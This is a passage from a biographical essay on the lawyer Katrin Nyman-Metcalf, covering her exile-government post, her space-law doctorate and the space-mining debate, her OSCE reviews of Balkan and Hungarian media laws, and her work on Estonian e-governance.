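# Katrin Nyman-Metcalf: a career from space law at Uppsala to technology law in Tallinn

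## Law studies at Uppsala, the Estonian government in exile and a doctorate in space law

Katrin Nyman-Metcalf (born 1963; some publishers print Nyman Metcalf) is an Estonian-Swedish lawyer who specialises in law and technology. Her first field was space law. She took a doctorate in it at Uppsala University in Sweden in 1999 and has worked on it ever since. She later became professor of law and technology at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). She also works on the law of digital government for the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises other countries on digital government and cyber security. Most of her consultancy has been in communications law, which covers broadcasting, telecommunications, the internet and their regulators. The University of Oslo, introducing her as a speaker, said she had worked in more than 50 countries. Since 2019 she has also written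 on artificial intelligence in public administration.

She took all her degrees at Uppsala. Salzburg Global Seminar's profile *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf*, last updated in May 2025, lists an LL.B., an LL.M. in international and European community law, and a doctorate. The dates of the earlier degrees are less certain. The International Institute of Communications' *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf (Dr)* dates her master's degree to 1986, while other accounts say she graduated from the law faculty in 1987. Translators call the long Swedish law degree of that period sometimes a bachelor's and sometimes a master's, so the two dates may refer to one degree or two.

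### State Secretary in exile

From 1990 to 1992, before the doctorate, she was State Secretary (*riigisekretär*) of the Estonian government in exile.

The government in exile rested on the argument that the Soviet takeover of Estonia in 1940 was unlawful. The Soviet Union invaded in June of that year, and in July the occupiers held an election with a single list of candidates, dominated by communists. The resulting parliament asked to join the Soviet Union. Under the Estonian constitution, the upper chamber had to approve any electoral law, and it had not approved the one used in this election. Jüri Uluots, the last prime minister before the occupation, also held that his successor's appointment was void and that the president's powers had therefore passed to him. In September 1944, as German forces retreated, Uluots appointed a government under Otto Tief. Soviet troops took Tallinn within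 days and captured most of the government's members. August Rei, the most senior of those who had reached Sweden, declared a formal government in exile on 12 January 1953. He did so in Oslo because Sweden, unlike Norway, banned such political activity.

The Estonian government in exile governed nobody, but it maintained the claim that the pre-war republic still existed in law, so that independence, if it came, would restore that state rather than create a new one. Estonia's consulate in New York did most of the diplomatic work, helped by the American refusal to recognise the Soviet annexation.

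Estonia's State Secretary today heads the Government Office, and ERR News warns in *Keit Kasemets* against confusing the post with that of a secretary of state in other large countries. The Government Office says in *Secretary of State* that it supports the government and the prime minister in planning and carrying out policy. The exile government had no ministries and little policy to carry out, so its State Secretary presumably handled the government's papers, meetings and correspondence. The post still had some standing. Heinrich Mark held it from 1953 to 1971 before he became acting prime minister, and Nyman-Metcalf, in her late twenties, took over from Arved Ruusa, who had served for 19 years.

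At a January round table in Stockholm during her term, representatives of the exile government met members of the Supreme Council, then the parliament in Tallinn, and of the Estonian Committee, which spoke for the citizens of the pre-war republic. They disagreed on a good deal but agreed that laws of the transition period would not bind a parliament later elected in an independent Estonia. The exile government also said it was ready to take political steps to support the transition. Estonia restored its independence on 20 August 1991. After a newly elected parliament took over state power in October 1992, Mark, by then prime minister carrying out the president's duties, handed his credentials to President Lennart Meri. Accounts differ on whether this happened on 7 or 8 October. The handover ended the exile government's mandate and her term in office.

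### Appropriation or use

The doctorate also addressed when a state may acquire territory. Its starting point is the Outer Space Treaty, which was opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect on 10 October that year. Under Article I, all states may explore and use outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies freely and on a basis of equality. They must do so for the benefit of all countries, and exploration and use are "the province of all mankind". Article II prohibits national appropriation, which means that no state may make any part of space or a celestial body its own. Hobe and de Man (2017) call Article II the central provision of international space law and read it as making outer space an international common.

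Article I lets states use space freely, but Article II forbids them to appropriate it by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". So an activity can count as use and still break Article II. Under the older law of territory, a state could gain title to unclaimed land by settling and governing it for long enough. Article II clearly rules this out in space, but space lawyers have long argued about whether it rules out anything more.

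Private actors make this harder, because Article II bans *national* appropriation and does not mention companies or individuals. Sterns and Tennen (2002) describe a crude attempt to exploit this, Dennis Hope's "Lunar Embassy", which sold deeds to an acre of the Moon for $16 on the theory that the ban does not apply to private owners. They rightly call the loophole "alleged" and the enterprise questionable, because a deed is worth something only if a state's courts will protect it, and a state that protects title to land on the Moon is exercising the sovereignty that Article II denies it. Article VI also makes each state responsible for what its private operators do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Sweden does this through licences. Under the *Swedish Act on Space Activities*, as reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, only the Swedish state may carry on space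 activities from Swedish territory without a licence. The act does not cover sounding rockets or the mere reception of signals from space.

Article VI settles who is responsible for a company but not what the company may keep, which is the subject of Nyman-Metcalf's thesis. In *Activities in space*, subtitled "appropriation or use?" and published by Iustus in 1999 as a 416-page book, she asked which activities in space and on celestial bodies fall under the freedom of use and which amount to appropriation. She asked because states had written the treaties for an age of exploration with few participants. By the late 1990s there were many more participants, some of them private, and they aimed to exploit space.

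She first examined the existing treaties and customary law, then the work of the organisations active in space law, and then each use of space, testing it against the two principles. She included what was then new, such as the agreement on the International Space Station. The station is a useful case for her question because the partner states keep jurisdiction over their own modules without claiming their orbit. A state can evidently control an object in space for decades without appropriating any part of space itself.

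She also examined the legal force of two phrases. "Province of all mankind", in Article I, is a general statement of purpose. "Common heritage of mankind", in the Moon Agreement of 1979, comes with specific rules. Nobody may own resources in place on the Moon, and the parties undertake to set up an international regime for mining when it is about to become feasible. If the second phrase applied to all of space, miners would have to give other countries a share or at least a say. But few states have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them, so only the vaguer phrase applies to most miners.

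Nyman-Metcalf concluded that the existing rules of space law are sound but too general. She thought space law also needed more specific rules and a system to make sure that states carry them out. She saw functional cooperation, in which states work together on a particular task, as the way to balance their interests. The result had to be feasible, benefit mankind, and respect both free use and non-appropriation.

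Suppose a company licensed by state A lands in a crater near the Moon's south pole, digs out a hundred tonnes of ice and sells it to a station that state B operates. Landing and digging are use, and state A is responsible for them. If the company also tells everyone else to keep out, a safety margin around working machinery is probably still use. But a permanent claim to the whole crater amounts to occupation, and if state A enforces it, state A is appropriating territory. State B will also want good title to the ice, which only state A's law can provide.

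Opinions differ on whether state A appropriates part of the Moon by declaring the ice to be the company's property. Those who say it does not compare the ice to fish. A trawler's operator owns the catch, but nobody infers that the flag state owns the sea. Those who say it does point to the words "by any other means" and add that ice, unlike fish, does not reproduce. Quantity also matters. Taking a hundred tonnes from a vast deposit has no noticeable effect on anyone else, but taking the last hundred tonnes from the only crater within reach ends every other state's freedom to use it. Some space lawyers object to this whole way of arguing. They think the profession has spent too long on physical tests, such as whether someone has moved the material, and too little time defining "use" and "appropriation" as activities.

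### National laws on mining, and her objection to them

For most of Nyman-Metcalf's career, the ownership of resources in space was a mainly academic question. Her article *Space for the benefit of mankind? New developments and old problems* appeared in the *Annals of Air and Space Law* in 2009. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own, transport and sell resources that they recover from asteroids and other bodies in space, while denying that it was claiming sovereignty over any of them. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. In *Sovereignty, Jurisdiction, and Property in Outer Space*, a doctoral thesis at Northumbria University, Cheney (2020) observed that such laws and an emerging mining industry had given real significance to a discussion that was previously rather academic.

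She commented on the change in an interview with Hamill-Stewart, *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf*, written for Salzburg Global. The interview has no clear date, but she described her thesis as 17 years old, which suggests about 2016. She was pleased that it was still topical but less pleased about the reason: "These profound questions of what you can do in space haven't been solved." She saw a real danger that the framework of agreement and common interest was eroding, and thought anything but a global framework for space "totally impractical". Companies worried her most. She said governments had managed to agree even during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share research results, whereas private firms put their own profits first and have no interest in preventing another Cold War.

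Some of the article's harsher lines are Hamill-Stewart's rather than Nyman-Metcalf's, including the inference that firms are likely to disregard international agreements. The article's example of a dangerous firm, the asteroid-mining company Planetary Resources, is also outdated, because a blockchain company bought it in 2018, before it had mined anything.

In these remarks she objects to states answering a common question separately, but she does not call mining unlawful. The case against her objection is fairly strong. Article II covers outer space and celestial bodies but does not mention material removed from them. State practice also supports this case, since both the United States and the Soviet Union brought back lunar samples and treated them as their own. Signatories of the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, affirm that extracting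 resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. *Breaking Up in Outer Space*, an article published in the Danish futures magazine Farsight after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, counted 21 signatories and noted that China, Russia and India were missing. The number has since passed fifty, with India signing in 2023 and Estonia in 2024.

Those numbers matter because, under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it establishes the agreement of the parties. If enough states pass mining laws and other states do not object, this practice could in time settle the lawful reading of Article II. But the provision concerns the parties as a whole, and China and Russia are parties to the Outer Space Treaty that remain outside the Accords. Practice among states that accept this reading is evidence for it but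 does not yet bind other states.

Her objection is hard to answer on one point, even for someone who accepts that a miner owns the ice. If state A and state B each license a different company to work the same crater, each state's law gives its own company good title to whatever it digs up, but only a rule that both states accept can determine which company may dig.

Her 2017 chapter, *National and international regulatory aspects of commercial space activities*, raised another possibility in its subtitle, "self-regulation as the way forward?" Under self-regulation, operators write standards and hold one another to them. This has some promise where they share a risk, such as debris filling the orbits, which would hurt every satellite company. It has much less promise where two firms want the same deposit, and it is in some tension with her suspicion, voiced at about the same time, of firms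 that put profit first.

The dispute is still open in 2026. The national laws stand, and no treaty rule or international court judgment has confirmed or overturned them. The American space lawyer Mark Sundahl told Farsight that working groups in The Hague and at the United Nations were trying to set ground rules before bases on the Moon need water. The UN group, whose plan of work runs to 2027, has the task of drafting recommended principles. Even if it succeeds, states will have guidance, not the specific, binding rules that Nyman-Metcalf asked for in 1999.

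### The European Space Agency and war in orbit

She also worked on space as an official. Estonia joined the European Space Agency (ESA) in 2015, and according to the University of Oslo she represented the country on the agency's International Relations Committee from that year until 2017, when she became its chairman. ESA's *Estonia* gives her term as chairman as 2019 to 2021, but ESA's *ECSL NPoC in Estonia* (2018), an announcement of 20 December 2018, already called her the current chairman. She therefore most likely held the post from 2017 to 2021, and 2019 may have been the start of a second term. Salzburg Global Seminar's profile still listed her as chair in May 2025, but it was apparently out of date.

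The 2018 announcement concerned another of her initiatives, which made TalTech's law institute the Estonian contact point of the European Centre for Space Law. Its example of a TalTech team building a small satellite shows how ordinary the field had become. Early on, the team asked the lawyers about radio frequencies, a matter of space and communications law proper. The engineers later returned for a launch agreement, which raised questions about contracts, jurisdiction and dispute settlement. Estonia had no national space law at the time.

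A year later, on 12 December 2019, she lectured at the Riga Graduate School of Law on whether the 1967 treaty was still relevant. She extended the problem of her thesis from ground to orbits by asking whether space is still free for all to use if private companies fill every useful orbit with constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. The companies would not be claiming to own the orbits, but newcomers would still find them full.

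In about 2021 she began to address security in public. In an article for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR on 4 September, Nyman-Metcalf (2021) asked whether space was the battlefield of the near future. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. Armed forces have used satellites since the first communications satellites flew. In issue 42 of its *Legal Gazette*, NATO (2022) described two groups of scholars who were compiling manuals of the existing law on military activity in space, the Woomera Manual and MILAMOS. Both groups modelled their work on the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and aimed to describe the law, not prescribe it.

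At TalTech she co-supervised Antonio Carlo's doctoral thesis in this area, *The Space-Cyber Nexus* (2024), on protecting critical infrastructure. Of the seven publications that TalTech files under space law, Carlo wrote five, alone or with others, and Nyman-Metcalf wrote one. The seventh is a 2012 magazine profile of her titled "A plot on the Moon, a home in Estonia".

On 11 February 2022, Nyman-Metcalf (2022) said in the newspaper *Postimees* that space law was her passion. After Russia invaded Ukraine later that month, she told Farsight that people's early hope of forgetting about jurisdictions and borders in space had worn off along with the novelty. Russian astronauts had waved the flags of Ukraine's breakaway republics aboard the space station. The treaty system had worked so far because countries wanted to cooperate, but she called it fragile, and she did not expect states to hold back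 from harming one another in space if they had the means. She thought one likely cause of trouble was satellite images of the ground, which can reveal things that matter in a war.

Her view of private companies had changed considerably since the Salzburg interview, in which she had said that private actors have no interest in preventing a new Cold War. In Farsight, she thought privatisation would on the whole help to stabilise security, because an attack in space also harms the attacker when the same firms serve civilians and armed forces. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since a company can weaken cooperation over resources and still discourage war.

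Events since then give her later view mixed support at best. Raju (2026) reports in *Space security governance*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook on armaments, that several countries sped up their pursuit of offensive and defensive space capabilities in 2025. The United States ordered a missile defence system with interceptors in space, and China and European states adopted policies that favour sovereign capabilities. A state that relies on its own satellites has less to lose from an attack on shared ones. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine with a cyberattack on the Ka-Sat satellite service of the American company Viasat, according to *The Space Domain and the Defence of Europe* (2026), published by the Tallinn think tank ICDS. Ukraine's forces depended on that service but Russia's did not, so the shared dependence Nyman-Metcalf counted on was missing.

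## Advising governments and international organisations on media and communications law

Nyman-Metcalf's doctoral thesis also dealt with the use of space for communications, according to a speaker's note that AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, published in about 2013. Satellites carry television and telephone traffic, so her subject was already fairly close to the law of stations and networks on the ground. That law used to be split into broadcasting law, which settles who may run a station and what it may or must show, and telecommunications law, which deals with networks, numbering, consumer contracts and radio frequencies. Now that the same cable carries television, telephone calls and the internet, some countries have merged their two regulators into one "converged" regulator. Salzburg Global Seminar's profile of Nyman-Metcalf also lists privacy, data protection, cyber issues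 and e-governance, the use of digital tools in government work, among her fields.

Most of what Nyman-Metcalf has written for governments distinguishes broadcasting from newspapers. Every country regulates broadcasting, partly because scarce frequencies have to be allotted and partly because of a long-standing belief in the power of television. Newspapers use no frequencies, and anyone can start one without displacing another, so she sees no reason for a state to license or even register them.

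### Missions and regulators

An adviser in this field may compare a draft law with international standards, write the draft, train officials or help set up a regulator. Setting up a regulator is probably the biggest of these jobs, because the new body needs a founding law, an income, trained staff, and a board that ministers cannot dismiss for decisions they dislike.

After a war, foreigners have sometimes done much of this work themselves. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the High Representative, the international official who oversees the peace settlement, merged the broadcasting and telecommunications commissions into a single regulator by decree on 2 March 2001, according to Babic (2001), *A Single Communications Regulation Agency*. Dieter Loraine, a British consultant who appears with Nyman-Metcalf in the AKOS note, was the regulator's acting deputy director general from 2001 to 2003. In Iraq,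 a British Foreign Office team drew up the framework for a media and telecommunications commission in January 2004. According to Media Landscapes' *Regulatory authorities*, the commission was to be funded by its licence fees and return any surplus to the treasury, and the print media needed no licence.

AKOS lists both countries among the places where Nyman-Metcalf worked on regulatory systems and professional training, along with the rest of the former Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Somalia. It does not name the agencies or distinguish the countries where she helped to build a regulator from those where she taught. She also led a European Union project supporting Albania's National Agency for Information Society, drafted communications and infrastructure laws in Serbia, and advised the judicial sector in Palestine on media and data protection. She did training work in Armenia, Jordan, Moldova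 and Turkmenistan, among other places. The note gives no dates, so it is unclear how much of this work she did between 1999, when she received her doctorate, and 2010. The first firm date in her advisory career appears to be February 2011, when the OSCE sent Hungary a legal analysis.

Her biographical notes show her work spreading to more countries. She had worked in more than 40, according to an undated note for the Estonian Human Rights Centre's annual conference from her time as head of TalTech's chair of law and technology. The University of Oslo's figure of more than 50 dates from 2017 or later. These totals presumably count a week's training course the same as a year spent drafting.

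The conference note also calls her head of the council of the centre, a non-governmental organisation in Tallinn. The International Digital Security Forum's note, which must be later because it gives her title as adjunct professor, calls her chairman of the centre's supervisory board. This is most likely the same post, since Estonian uses one word, *nõukogu*, for both kinds of body. The forum adds that she has published extensively on human rights, especially freedom of expression.

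### Macedonia's media law, step by step

All her published reviews appear to be for the Representative on Freedom of the Media of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), who monitors press freedom and commissions reviews of media laws. The International Institute of Communications says she also regularly provides analysis for the European Commission. For the OSCE, she has reviewed laws or draft laws from Hungary, Macedonia (now North Macedonia) and Bosnia. The OSCE's online list also includes her *Legal analysis of the law on making amendments and supplements*, on Armenian television and radio, and three more reviews on Moldova. Such reviews, which do not bind governments, are common. The OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR) alone has issued more than 500 in over 20 years (ODIHR, 2025).

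The most eventful case was in Macedonia. According to IREX's *Europe & Eurasia Media Sustainability Index 2014* (2014), the Ministry of Information Society and Administration proposed a single law for broadcasting, print and online media in early April 2013, to go through parliament by urgent procedure. As a candidate for EU membership, Macedonia had to adapt its law to the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, but that directive covers television and video on demand, not newspapers. Journalists were already suspicious because police had forcibly removed them from parliament's press gallery in December 2012.

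The OSCE Representative, Dunja Mijatović, commissioned a review of Macedonia's draft media law from Nyman-Metcalf, who delivered *Legal Analysis of the Draft Law on Media and Audiovisual Media Services* in May 2013. She worked from an English translation, went through the articles in order and did not compare the draft with other Macedonian laws.

She started from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bound Macedonia. The article protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. It allows states to license broadcasting. Restrictions on expression must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim, such as public safety or the reputation of others, and be "necessary in a democratic society". She added the directive and several non-binding Council of Europe recommendations on public broadcasters and independent regulators.

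She then compared the draft with the Convention. Article 4 allowed limits on expression to protect morals or prevent unrest, aims similar to those in the Convention, but did not require the limits to be necessary. An official could have banned a report simply because it might upset people, so she asked for a necessity condition to be added. Another paragraph troubled her more, because it prohibited censorship except where those same limits applied. She uses "censorship" to mean checking content before publication or making publishers ask permission. Punishing libel in court after publication is not censorship in this sense, so a ban on censorship needs no exceptions.

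Her main objection was to Article 52, which required print publications to register. She argued that a press register served no useful purpose, because publishers were already registered under tax and company law, and criminal law already covered incitement and child pornography. Even a formality, she added, can discourage people from publishing. She wanted the article deleted, along with the registration of electronic publications. The draft defined electronic publications through so many exclusions that she found it "hard to see what remains included".

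She also sharply criticised some provisions that look friendly to journalists. Article 11 gave them the right to express their opinions. She wanted the article removed because, in a state under the rule of law, people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and granting such a freedom by statute implies that it comes from the state. The article also tried to protect journalists from dismissal over their views, but she pointed out that a religious programme might fairly dismiss "a rabid atheist". She had a similar objection to the articles on self-regulation. She supported the media having their own code of ethics, but thought that a code required by law is no longer self-regulation.

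She was milder about the regulator, whose rules she found mostly in line with European practice. She thought nine years too long a term for council members and suggested four or five, with one renewal. She also wanted civil society to have a guaranteed part in choosing them, and terms that end at different times so that the council never loses all its experience at once. One article let the regulator revoke a licence if a publisher ignored a reminder to supply information. She proposed a warning, then a fine with a new deadline, perhaps repeated, with revocation only as a last resort. She also commented on small details, objecting to a compulsory rubber stamp as old-fashioned and asking what unit the draft's broadcasting fee of 190 was in.

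By July the ministry had a second draft. In *Comments on the Second Draft of the Draft Law on Media*, Nyman-Metcalf (2013) noted several improvements. The ministry had removed the article on registering print media, and limits on expression now referred to the constitution and international law. But the definition of a journalist, the monitoring of broadcasters, the ownership rules and the quotas for national music had changed little or not at all. She thought a new, much shorter law covering only audiovisual media would have been better than many small amendments.

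The OSCE's public statements in July 2013 are hard to reconcile. On 10 July, the OSCE (2013) quoted Mijatović as saying, after a day of talks in Vienna, that she and the minister had been able to "resolve all issues that we considered problematic". Twelve days later, after a third review, an OSCE (2013) press release listed five problems, including the regulator's powers, high penalties and, again, the definition of a journalist. The government then split the text into two laws, as a Council of Europe expert had advised. The South East European Media Observatory's *Flash report 2* called the division mechanical because print and online media were still regulated. In August, according to EDRi's *Macedonia* (2013), a coalition of nine civic associations demanded that parliament withdraw both bills.

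Parliament adopted them on 25 December 2013. According to IREX, it did so only after the government had promised to exempt print and online media from the regulatory framework, with an amendment for online media due by the end of January 2014. Nyman-Metcalf had asked for much the same in May, as had most of the country's journalists. The government made the final concession in an agreement with the journalists' leading association, so her review was at most partly responsible for it.

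Neither she nor the journalists got what they wanted on the definition of a journalist, as the law tied the status to a contract with a newsroom. She had warned that a definition could deprive some people in the media of legal protection, and IREX found that bloggers and citizen journalists indeed had no right to protect their sources. Mijatović nevertheless said in February 2014, "These are good laws," according to the OSCE (2014), and added that they included most of her office's substantive comments. Her assessment is fair for the largest change but too generous for the rest.

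### Hungary and Bosnia

Nyman-Metcalf reviewed Hungary's media legislation after parliament had passed two media acts in 2010. The OSCE had already commissioned one assessment, Jakubowicz's *Legal review of and recommendations to the Hungarian media package*. Nyman-Metcalf's *Legal Analysis of Hungarian Media Legislation* came next, and was most likely the analysis that Mijatović sent to the government on 28 February 2011. It assessed the legislation against Hungary's OSCE commitments on press freedom. According to the OSCE (2011), the analysis recommended that Hungary delete the registration requirements and the duty of balanced coverage, clarify vague terms, write different rules for print, broadcast and online media, leave the press to regulate itself, and change how it appointed the regulator.

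At the time, Hungary was amending the acts at the European Commission's request. By 8 March it had adopted the changes, and Mijatović said that they did not reflect the recommendations. The government had had the analysis for eight days at most, and had probably agreed the text with the Commission before it arrived. Later amendments went further. According to *Media Laws*, a page on The Orange Files, a website about Hungarian politics, Mijatović said in May 2012 that they had met many of the OSCE's earlier objections, though she still saw a threat to pluralism and to the media's political independence.

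The Bosnian review, of October 2013, concerned networks more than news. The draft was to replace a very short communications law that worked only because the regulator had supplemented it with its own rules. In *Legal Analysis of the Draft Law on Electronic Communications*, Nyman-Metcalf (2013) again cited Article 10, because she held that free media also depend on the technical side of communications. She also cited the Council of Europe's recommendation on independent regulators. She thought most of the draft was sound, but worried that it described the powers of the Council of Ministers, Bosnia's central government, so loosely that ministers could steer a regulator that was working well. She wrote that politicians should make policy but stay out of the regulator's decisions and rule-making.

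She therefore recommended that the law state the grounds for dismissing council members more tightly, provide for a deadlock over appointments, and guarantee money from the state budget if fees fell short. The ministries of Bosnia's two constituent entities should have a right to comment on certain technical rules, but not to veto them. She also found a clear legal mistake in the draft, which set fines for breaking rulebooks that nobody had yet written.

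The draft was apparently never adopted. In a report on Bosnia's media, Osservatorio Balcani Caucaso Transeuropa (2026) still treats the Law on Communications as the country's framework and devotes a section to the need for reform.

### Foreign models and ignored advice

Critics of foreign legal advice complain that it transplants other countries' models and that governments ignore it. Defenders of Hungary's media laws made the first complaint. Koltay and Lapsanszky wrote that most opponents of the laws believed they knew the only possible path to democratic media legislation. They were not writing about Nyman-Metcalf in particular, but she did give Hungary and Macedonia much the same advice on registration and the print media.

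In her reviews, Nyman-Metcalf treats Article 10 as binding but leaves much else to each country, including its legislative style, how it appoints its regulator, and whether it has one regulator or two. Her advice sometimes depends on local conditions. She thought Macedonia's ownership limits might rule out too many buyers in such a small country. She also opposed funding the regulator from the public broadcasting fee, although the Council of Europe's expert accepted this. In a footnote to her July comments, she acknowledged that Europe has different models but argued that a country that cannot raise the fee much because people are too poor should spend all of it on programmes.

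The crudest transplant in the Macedonian draft came from the drafters themselves, who had copied a definition mentioning "Member States" from the EU directive. She had to ask what the states were members of. Still, the objection has some force against her too, because she preferred a short law that mostly followed the directive, and an adviser who reads a translation without the country's other statutes cannot easily tell how a new rule will fit. She discussed these problems at more length in a 2013 journal article, *Legislative drafting challenges in communications regulation*.

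Besides ignoring advice, governments may use it as cover. APC, an international network for internet rights, published a protest that called Macedonia's public consultations an "alibi" that lent a "veil of legitimacy" to a decision already taken. The government told the public that the OSCE and Council of Europe reports disagreed, but the South East European Media Observatory found this to be untrue. Nyman-Metcalf's footnote confirms the Observatory's finding, as it gives the broadcasting fee as the only substantive difference between the reports.

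She seems to think that governments need not follow their advisers' recommendations. In the Bosnian review she praised a clause that required the authorities to hold consultations and take the proposals into account, but not to adopt them. By that standard, a government may reject half of an expert's points if it has considered them. Macedonia's ministry defended itself by saying it had accepted around 300 suggestions, which is little evidence of how it considered the ones it refused.

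## Professor in Tallinn and legal expert at the e-Governance Academy

Nyman-Metcalf had been a professor in Tallinn for about a year when the OSCE sent Hungary her analysis in February 2011. She was the first head of TalTech's chair of law and technology, founded on 1 March 2010. According to Tallinn Law School's annual research report, *Sotsiaalteaduskonna õiguse instituudi teadus- ja arendustegevuse aastaaruanne 2010*, the university wanted the chair because technology was a priority for Estonia and lawyers specialising in it were scarce worldwide. The chair was to concentrate on information law, industrial property and copyright.

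The new post makes 2010 the most likely year for her move to Estonia, but she may have come earlier. The title of Tänavsuu's 2012 magazine profile, *Krunt Kuu peal, kodu Eestis* ("A plot on the Moon, a home in Estonia"), suggests that she had a home there by then.

She spent much of her first year making contacts abroad. In December 2010 she visited Stockholm University's master's programmes in IT law and intellectual property law, and described Estonia's digital government to an invited group of researchers on legal reform. In 2011 she was setting up TalTech's master's programme in law and technology, and travelled to Stanford and Berkeley to discuss cooperation. Tallinn Law School's report for 2011 lists media regulation in developing countries, the regulation of technology, and air and space law among the chair's research directions, but does not name e-governance, so she seems to have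 come to that subject gradually.

She still headed the chair in 2013, according to Tallinn Law School's report for that year. She also headed it in 2014, when the popular-science magazine *Horisont* ran a seven-page interview with her, *Uued tuuled õigusteaduses* (2014), or "New winds in legal science". By then she may already have been head of research at the e-Governance Academy. The Estonian Human Rights Centre's conference note gives both titles but no date. The first firm date for the academy post comes from *e-governance e-Estonia* (2016), her slides for a talk in Strasbourg on 14 November 2016.

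By 2018 her work had shifted toward the academy. A speaker's note for that year's e-Governance Conference lists her as the academy's programme director of research and legal aspects and as a visiting professor at TalTech. In 2019 her TalTech title was adjunct professor of communications law. Undated notes from the International Institute of Communications and the International Digital Security Forum list her as a senior legal expert at the academy. These notes are probably later, although her Salzburg Global Seminar profile, which appears to be outdated, still listed her as programme director.

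The academy was active in more than 50 countries by 2016, according to her Strasbourg slides, and part of its work is legal. In *Developing legal frameworks for digital governance*, the academy argues that digital government is only as strong as its legal foundations, because authorities and companies need legal certainty and the public needs a reason to trust the services. Nyman-Metcalf's best-documented legal projects abroad are the one she led in Albania and one to develop media regulation in Palestine, which she was working on in 2011. The Palestinian project is listed among the activities of her university chair, and it is unclear whether the academy was involved in either project.

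### Why she wants few special laws

She set out her view of the law in "e-Governance in Law and by Law", a chapter in *Regulating eTechnologies in the European Union* (2014), edited by Tanel Kerikmäe, the law school's director. She returned to it in *How to build e-governance in a digital society* (2019), an article in the Catalan public-law journal *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic*. She opens the chapter by teasing enthusiasts who expect corruption to end because no computer asks for a 100-euro bribe. She is no kinder to people who oppose new technology on principle, whom she calls Luddites. She sees e-governance as "just a way of doing things", which does good or harm depending on how a state uses it.

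Nyman-Metcalf argues that an online application for a building permit is still a permit application, so the existing laws on planning and administrative procedure should govern it. If a state passes a separate act on electronic applications instead, it creates what she calls a parallel system. A builder who applies online may then have a different deadline or right of appeal from a neighbour who applies by post, and each time parliament amends one act it has to remember the other. The authorities must also run two procedures, which uses up the savings that were the reason for going online.

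Special laws also become outdated quickly. Kerikmäe's introduction to the 2014 volume quotes a rule of the Estonian government's chief information officer, Taavi Kotka, that no vital public information system may be more than 13 years old. A statute that described the technology in detail would need replacing about as often. Nyman-Metcalf adds that such a statute can entrench an old technology and hold back new ones.

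She thinks states write these laws anyway because they treat e-governance as a matter for IT departments and bring in lawyers late. The lawyers then feel they must write rules as complicated as the technology. She thinks they should instead check existing laws for obstacles. Some are trivial, such as a rule that a decision must be on blue paper or that a person must raise the right hand. A small amendment can remove these.

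Nyman-Metcalf accepts that signatures need special rules. No law defines a pen, because the pen has no bearing on whether a signature is valid. The validity of a digital signature may depend on the device and the codes, so the law has to define such a signature and give it the same force as one in ink. Legislators cannot rely on courts to work this out alone. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Minyan Wang, in which an American court accepted telegrams as signatures in 1869, but another refused a fax in 1996 on the grounds that it was only chirps and beeps.

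Her advice to have few special laws still allows for many special rules. Estonia passed an act on databases in 1997, later repealed it and moved its main provisions into the Public Information Act. The technical rules are in government regulations, which she calls a conscious choice because ministers can change them quickly. This also gives parliament less say in how authorities exchange personal data. She also wants a central e-governance body with powers set by law, because the databases belong to authorities of equal rank and someone has to be able to direct them.

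*E-governance* (2003), a paper on the legal environment, distinguished two approaches then in use: separate regulations for each question, and a single regulation containing the principles for all of e-government. Nyman-Metcalf takes neither approach. A single regulation has the advantage over hers that citizens can find the rules in one place, whereas in Estonia they are scattered over several acts and regulations. Kerikmäe also doubted "technologically neutral" regulation, which he thought impossible in the European Union for the time being because its members were at such different stages. This is less of a problem for her, since most of her advice is for one state reforming its own laws.

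### Digital identity and X-Road

In e-governance, Nyman-Metcalf looks for interactivity, meaning people can carry out transactions online, and interoperability, meaning databases can exchange data. She does not count a set of ministry websites as e-governance.

Interactivity changes the legal position because users must identify themselves. Anyone may read public information without giving a name, and some countries forbid officials to ask why a person wants it. But an authority that pays a benefit or registers a company online must know whom it is dealing with. Everyone in Estonia has a lifelong 11-digit personal code, given at birth or on immigration. Adults must have an ID card, which comes with a four-digit number for logging in and a five-digit number for signing. A card reader cost around 10 euros in 2019, and banks often gave them away. People could use a mobile phone instead for about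 one euro a month.

The same identity works for tax, prescriptions, banking and voting. Her slides list 1,265,423 active cards in April 2016, covering more than 92% of the population, and about 281 million digital signatures since 2002. She also explains that a person's records stay in the databases and the card only gives access to them, though many people believe the chip holds them.

Using one card for every service is convenient, but a fault in the card can affect them all. In 2017 researchers found a security flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 Estonian ID cards, and in November the government suspended the certificates of cards that had not yet been updated. Nyman-Metcalf's slides list "no single point of failure" among the principles of the Estonian system, which describes the databases better than the card.

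X-Road is the data exchange layer that connects the databases. The population, health insurance and vehicle registers each remain with their own keeper and connect through their own security server, so there is no central store of personal data. According to the slides, X-Road had more than 900 connected organisations, registers and databases in 2016, carried over 350 million transactions a year and had run for 14 years without downtime.

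This arrangement makes it practical to apply the once-only principle, under which the state may not ask people for data it already holds. Estonian law also forbids an authority to set up a database of information that another database already contains. Nyman-Metcalf sees this as a gain in accuracy as well as convenience. If five authorities each keep a person's address, four of them may have the wrong one after the person moves.

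### An official looks up a record

A town official handling an application for a local benefit may have to confirm that the applicant lives in the town, and the population register holds the address. In a paper-based system, the official would ask the applicant for a certificate or write to the register, and a clerk there would send a copy. Nyman-Metcalf regards the requesting and sending as the weak points, because data can get lost or become outdated on the way, and the applicant will never learn who read the copy.

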